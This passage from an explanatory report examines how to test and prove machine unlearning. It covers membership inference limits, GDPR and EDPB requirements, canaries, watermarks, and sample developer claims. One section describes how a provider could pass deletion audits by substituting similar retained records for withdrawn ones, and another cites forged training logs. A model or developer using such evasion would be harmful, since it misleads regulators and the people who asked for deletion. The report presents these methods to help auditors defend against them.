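The attacks described so far use only the unlearned model, but some observers may also have the original. Naderloui and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing the two versions can reveal which records a developer deleted, even when the new version alone does not. Retraining offers no protection against this, since a retrained model also differs from the original.

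*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that unlearning can also make retained records easier to identify, and that its attack needs only a few shadow models because it doesn't fit a separate rule to each record. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* studies leakage beyond the forget set as well. If the clinic had published its original model, or an insurer had kept a file of its predictions, a pass on the unlearned model would be evidence of protection only against attackers who had neither.

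## What a developer, auditor or regulator may claim from the result

If the clinic's unlearned model withstands a strong attack on well-matched records, the clinic can cite the result as evidence that it did what the 100 patients asked. It can offer this evidence to the patients and to a data protection authority that wants proof. But the result doesn't settle whether the clinic has complied with the law, because the law gives people rights over information about themselves, and unlearning tests concern only particular training records.

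### What European law requires

The European right to erasure, in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), lets a person require an organisation to erase personal data "concerning him or her" without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using it. Article 17 doesn't mention trained models or retraining, and it sets no test for whether erasure has worked.

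Data concerning a person can include more than the records that person supplied. If a novelist asks a developer to erase her data and the developer unlearns only the posts she wrote, the retain set may still contain interviews with her and reviews of her work. A model retrained without the posts might still give her home town, yet that model is the ideal result under PrivLeak and forget quality. The developer first has to decide which records concern her, and a membership test can't check that decision.

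The most detailed official guidance on models is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national authorities' use of the GDPR consistent. The EDPB adopted it after the Irish authority asked when a model counts as *anonymous*. If a developer can show that operating a model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Both likelihoods are judged against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

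The EDPB mentions membership inference as something an attacker might realistically do and as one of several attacks developers can test against, but it sets no maximum AUC or attack accuracy. It warns that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". This matches the mathematics of unlearning, in which a failed attack puts no upper limit on ε.

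An average score is poor evidence under this standard, because a model fails if it exposes even one patient. A model with an AUC of 0.51 could still do that, so the clinic would need results for individual records. It would also need to test the records of the 9,900 patients who remain, because an unlearning test covers only the 100 who left. Even a perfect result on that test couldn't show that the whole model is anonymous.

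In one respect, though, the legal standard is less strict than the strongest tests. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the cost and time an attack would take, the technology available and the other information an attacker might have. Few outsiders could train 256 shadow models on the clinic's records, so a leak that only such an attack can find might not make anyone identifiable in law. The EDPB expects different levels of testing for a model that anyone can use and one that only employees can use. It also wants authorities to consider attackers who have the model itself, and testing only through a chat window would not cover them.

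Developers have to keep evidence as well as run tests. The EDPB advises authorities to look for reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer's measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### Retraining as a remedy

The EDPB mentions retraining once, as an example of how a developer might remedy unlawful training, and doesn't make it the standard for erasure. An authority may take such a remedy into account when deciding whether a harsher measure is proportionate. Authorities can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. In the United States, the Federal Trade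 Commission has also used model deletion as an enforcement tool.

The EDPB's opinion includes unlearning among the extra safeguards a developer might offer. People could report personal data that a model has memorised and explain how to reproduce the output, and the developer could then try unlearning techniques. The EDPB also mentions techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training, but does not require a comparison with a retrained model.

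European authorities chose the right to erasure as the subject of their 2025 joint enforcement action, according to CMS's *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) makes the right to erasure*. The action covered erasure generally rather than trained models in particular.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The law may soon distinguish more clearly between removing data from a model and keeping it out of the outputs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that includes a new Article 9(5) on the use of especially sensitive data, such as health records, in AI development. Under the proposed text, as reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data, and to remove any they later found in a dataset or model. If removal required "disproportionate effort", they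 would instead have to prevent the model from using the data to produce outputs and prevent anyone from disclosing it to third parties.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the Commission's explanation that the exception would apply particularly when removing memorised data required re-engineering the model. A developer could then comply without making its model resemble a retrained one. Extraction tests would be more relevant evidence than a comparison with retraining. Membership inference would still matter for a model trained only on patients with one disease, because a filter on its outputs wouldn't necessarily hide who was in the training data.

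The clinic probably couldn't use this exception for patients who withdrew. Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) interpret it as covering sensitive data that remains despite a developer's efforts to avoid it, whereas the clinic collected health records on purpose.

None of this is law yet. The EU member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, according to reporting by Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) cited in Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text can begin only after that.

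Two parts of the member states' position affect deletion requests. First, as White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they rejected a Commission proposal under which data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily count as personal. A narrower definition could have made it easier to call a model anonymous. Second, Cornelißen describes a new article that would expressly allow developers to train on personal data without consent if they have a *legitimate interest* that outweighs the person's rights. Many developers already rely on this basis, though its use for training has been disputed. People would then have no consent to withdraw, so they would have to object to the use of their data, and the developer could argue that it had overriding reasons to continue.

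### What each party is able to test

The claims that people can support depend on their access as well as on the result.

| Party | What it usually has | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights and code | How the unlearned model compares with held-out records or retrained models under named attacks |
| Regulator, or auditor with the developer's cooperation | Whatever the developer provides, plus any legal power to demand more | The same, and whether the developer's records support its account |
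| Outside researcher with downloaded weights | The model, but not its full training data | That the model can reproduce a particular text, or still recognises planted canaries |
| Person who asked for deletion | The model's outputs and their own records | That the model still produces particular information about them |

The person who asked for deletion has the least access but may still find decisive evidence. If a developer claims to have blocked a chatbot from giving out a private address, one prompt that reproducibly produces the address refutes the claim. The same prompt doesn't necessarily refute a claim that the developer removed the person's records, because the address may also appear in someone else's records.

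### Why outsiders struggle to prove membership

It is harder for a person to prove that a developer trained on their data at all. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, which the EDPB lists among its references on inference from models, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that outsiders can't do this reliably for commercial models with an ordinary membership inference attack. To make a convincing accusation, an outsider must know the attack's false positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag the data if the developer had not used it. Measuring that rate would mean training many models without the disputed text and counting how often the attack flagged it anyway, but outsiders have neither the rest of the training data nor the computing power.

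Testing the attack on other unseen texts doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag a particular text. Suppose that half of all training runs without a certain article would still, by chance, produce a model that predicts it very well, while no run would do so for any other unseen article. An attack that flags texts with low loss would wrongly identify the article as training data in half of those runs, but an accuser who tested the attack on the other articles would measure a false positive rate of zero.

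Choosing more similar texts brings other difficulties. An outsider could compare a newspaper's articles from just before a model's cut-off date with its articles from just after. But the developer may have last collected that newspaper's articles a year before the cut-off, so the supposed members were never in the training data. Some developers also add newer data later without changing the official cut-off date.

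Unpublished drafts can mislead for a different reason, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely. A developer trains a model on web pages after deleting every excerpt from the books. The model would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data included reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. An author who compared published text with drafts could wrongly conclude that the developer had used the books.

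This argument applies much less to a developer testing its own model. The developer already knows whether it used the article and, if the article was in a late stage of training, may be able to retrain without it. A regulator with access to the training data can also look for the article there. For anyone else, the argument makes a successful attack on an unlearned model weaker evidence, because a retrained model might have produced the same result.

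Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a hypothetical court case in which an auditor uses an attack to show that a company trained on sensitive data. The company responds by running the same attack on similar records that it never used, and the attack flags many of those too. Rezaei and Liu conclude that attacks can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably show which of them were in the training data. This depends on the kind of similarity, since the attacks that Duan and colleagues tested rarely flagged training passages with one token changed at random. Lightly edited reprints of a newspaper article could be harder to distinguish from the original.

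### Evidence that an outsider can prepare in advance

Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a random canary. A newspaper could choose a nine-digit number at random for each article and hide it in the web page's code, where readers would not see it. Later, it would measure how well the model predicts the real number and rank the result among all the possible numbers, or a large random sample of them. If there are N possible numbers and the newspaper accuses the developer only when the real one is among the k best predicted, then

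false positive rate ≤ k/N.

If the newspaper chooses its number at random from a billion possibilities and accuses the developer only when that number is among the ten million the model predicts best, the false accusation rate is at most 1%. More generally, when a model has not trained on the number or on anything influenced by it, the chance that the number is among the k best predicted of N is at most k/N, because the newspaper was equally likely to choose any of the N. The newspaper therefore doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model or to train another one.

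The same numbers could help test a deletion. If the numbers hidden in the articles still ranked unusually high after the developer claimed to have removed the articles, the newspaper would have strong evidence that the removal was incomplete. An ordinary ranking would be weaker evidence that the removal was complete, because the developer might have removed the hidden numbers but not the articles. The newspaper would also need access to the probabilities the model assigns to text.

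A *watermark* spreads the random signal through the text. The publisher's software secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the effect when only 5% of the training text had a watermark. But the publisher has to let software influence its wording before publication, which many newspapers might refuse to do.

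The last kind of evidence is extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model produce a long and distinctive passage. A model is unlikely to produce 50 exact words of unusual prose by chance, but extraction doesn't reveal where it learned them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a retrained model can complete deleted passages when near-duplicates or fragments remain in its training data. An extracted article therefore shows that its text probably reached the model somehow, but not that the developer kept the newspaper's own copy.

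### What a provider's records can prove

Since the developer knows what it trained on, a regulator might prefer to inspect its training logs, but the developer could falsify them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers how the owner of a private model might answer an outsider's accusation that the model was trained on a particular record. A forged log of the kind that Thudi and colleagues described could seem to show that the record was never used.

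*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* extends this to deletion. In one kind of verification, an inspector recalculates the logged steps of retraining and checks that no batch contains a deleted record. In another, people plant deliberately mislabeled records before training, ask for those records to be deleted, and then check whether the model still repeats the wrong labels.

The paper describes a way for a provider to pass both checks. The provider retrains on the retained records, but whenever an ordinary batch would have contained a withdrawn patient, it substitutes the most similar retained patient with the same outcome. Every step in the log is genuine, so even trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct would not reveal the substitution. The new model never trains on the withdrawn records, but they still determine which retained patients it trains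 on most.

Thudi and colleagues described a method that takes less computation and forges only the log, but an inspector can detect the forgery by requiring the recalculated steps to match exactly.

To prevent the first method, an inspector has to control how the provider selects batches. The provider could commit to a fixed retain set, and the inspector could then supply the random seed that determines the order of the records. Training on the whole retain set at every step would also leave the provider no batches to choose, but it is impractical for most large models.

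### A newspaper asks for removal

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove 1,800 articles by one of its columnists. The newspaper can't rely on Article 17 of the GDPR, because that right belongs to the people the personal data is about. Its request would need another basis, such as copyright or an expired licence. The columnist could make her own request about information concerning her, but that would involve a different forget set, including articles by other people. Her request might also fail, because the right does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, as the Irish Data Protection Commission explains in its guidance, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

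The developer runs an unlearning method and wants to announce:

> We have deleted all of this columnist's articles from our model. Privacy tests confirm that no trace of her work remains.

No membership test could support the second sentence, because that sentence covers the columnist's style, her opinions and every quotation from her work, as well as attacks that nobody has tried. Even the first sentence is doubtful if other websites in the training data reprinted some of the articles.

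Now suppose the developer had prepared unusually well. It used the newspaper's archive only in the last stage of training, kept a copy of the model from before that stage, and held back a random tenth of each writer's articles. With invented results, it could publish this instead:

> We tried to remove the influence of 1,800 articles from version 4 of our model, then tested whether someone who can see the model's probabilities could tell these articles from others by the same columnist that we never used. We tested 1,620 of them; the other 180 have close copies elsewhere in our training data, and we do not claim to have removed their influence. For comparison, we used 180 of the columnist's articles, which remained from 200 held back at random before training after we excluded 20 with close copies. A classifier that used only the words of the articles could not separate the two sets (AUC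 0.51, 95% interval 0.47 to 0.55). We also repeated the last stage of training five times without the columnist's articles, changing only the random seed. We tried three attacks on the original model and chose the most successful before testing the unlearned one. It subtracts the loss of the copy we saved before the last stage. Its AUC was 0.71 on the original model, 0.53 on the unlearned model (95% interval 0.49 to 0.57) and 0.48 to 0.52 on the retrained models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 9 of the 180 held-back articles (5%), it flagged 31% of the tested articles on the original model, 8% on the unlearned model and 4–6% on the retrained models. Given the first 50 words of each tested article, the original model completed the next 50 exactly for 37 articles, the unlearned model for two and the retrained models for one to three. We did not run an attack that fits a separate rule to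 each article, test compressed or further trained versions of the model, or test what the model knows about the columnist's opinions or style. We assume that our search found all close copies. Customers who downloaded the original model may still have it.

These results support a claim that unlearning greatly reduced this attack's success, but they don't show that the unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one. The interval for the AUC extends to 0.57. If the attack's scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC that high would mean that about a third of the original separation between the two sets remained.

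The 8% figure is also uncertain. With only 180 held-back articles, the attack's actual false positive rate could be from about 2% to 9%, so the unlearned articles may be no easier to flag than new ones. The unlearned model's AUC is higher than those of all five retrained models, but a sixth retrained model would also have a one in six chance of scoring highest. The developer could reduce this uncertainty by retraining more models and by holding back more articles in future training runs.

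The two articles that the unlearned model still completes don't prove that the method failed, since the retrained models complete about as many. The newspaper may still object to these completions. If its licence forbids the model to reproduce its articles, the developer would need to block those outputs as well, wherever the model learned the words.

A regulator who received this statement could ask for the list of excluded articles, the record of the random selection and the scores for each article. If these showed no problems, the regulator could accept that the developer had tested a specific claim properly. The regulator couldn't conclude that the model was anonymous, because the test covered only one columnist's articles, not the personal data of everyone else in the training set.

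Most developers would have much less to report. If the articles had been scattered through the main training run, with none held back and no affordable way to retrain, the developer might be able to state only this:

> We applied an unlearning method to 1,800 articles. Before unlearning, the model completed 37 of them exactly from their first 50 words, and it now completes two. We have no matched articles or retrained model for comparison, so we do not know how much the articles still influence the model.

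The newspaper could run the same prompts itself to check the copying result. If it found a third article the model still completed, it could show the developer's count was wrong. It would still need the developer's training data to find out whether the passage came from the deleted article or a copy on another site.
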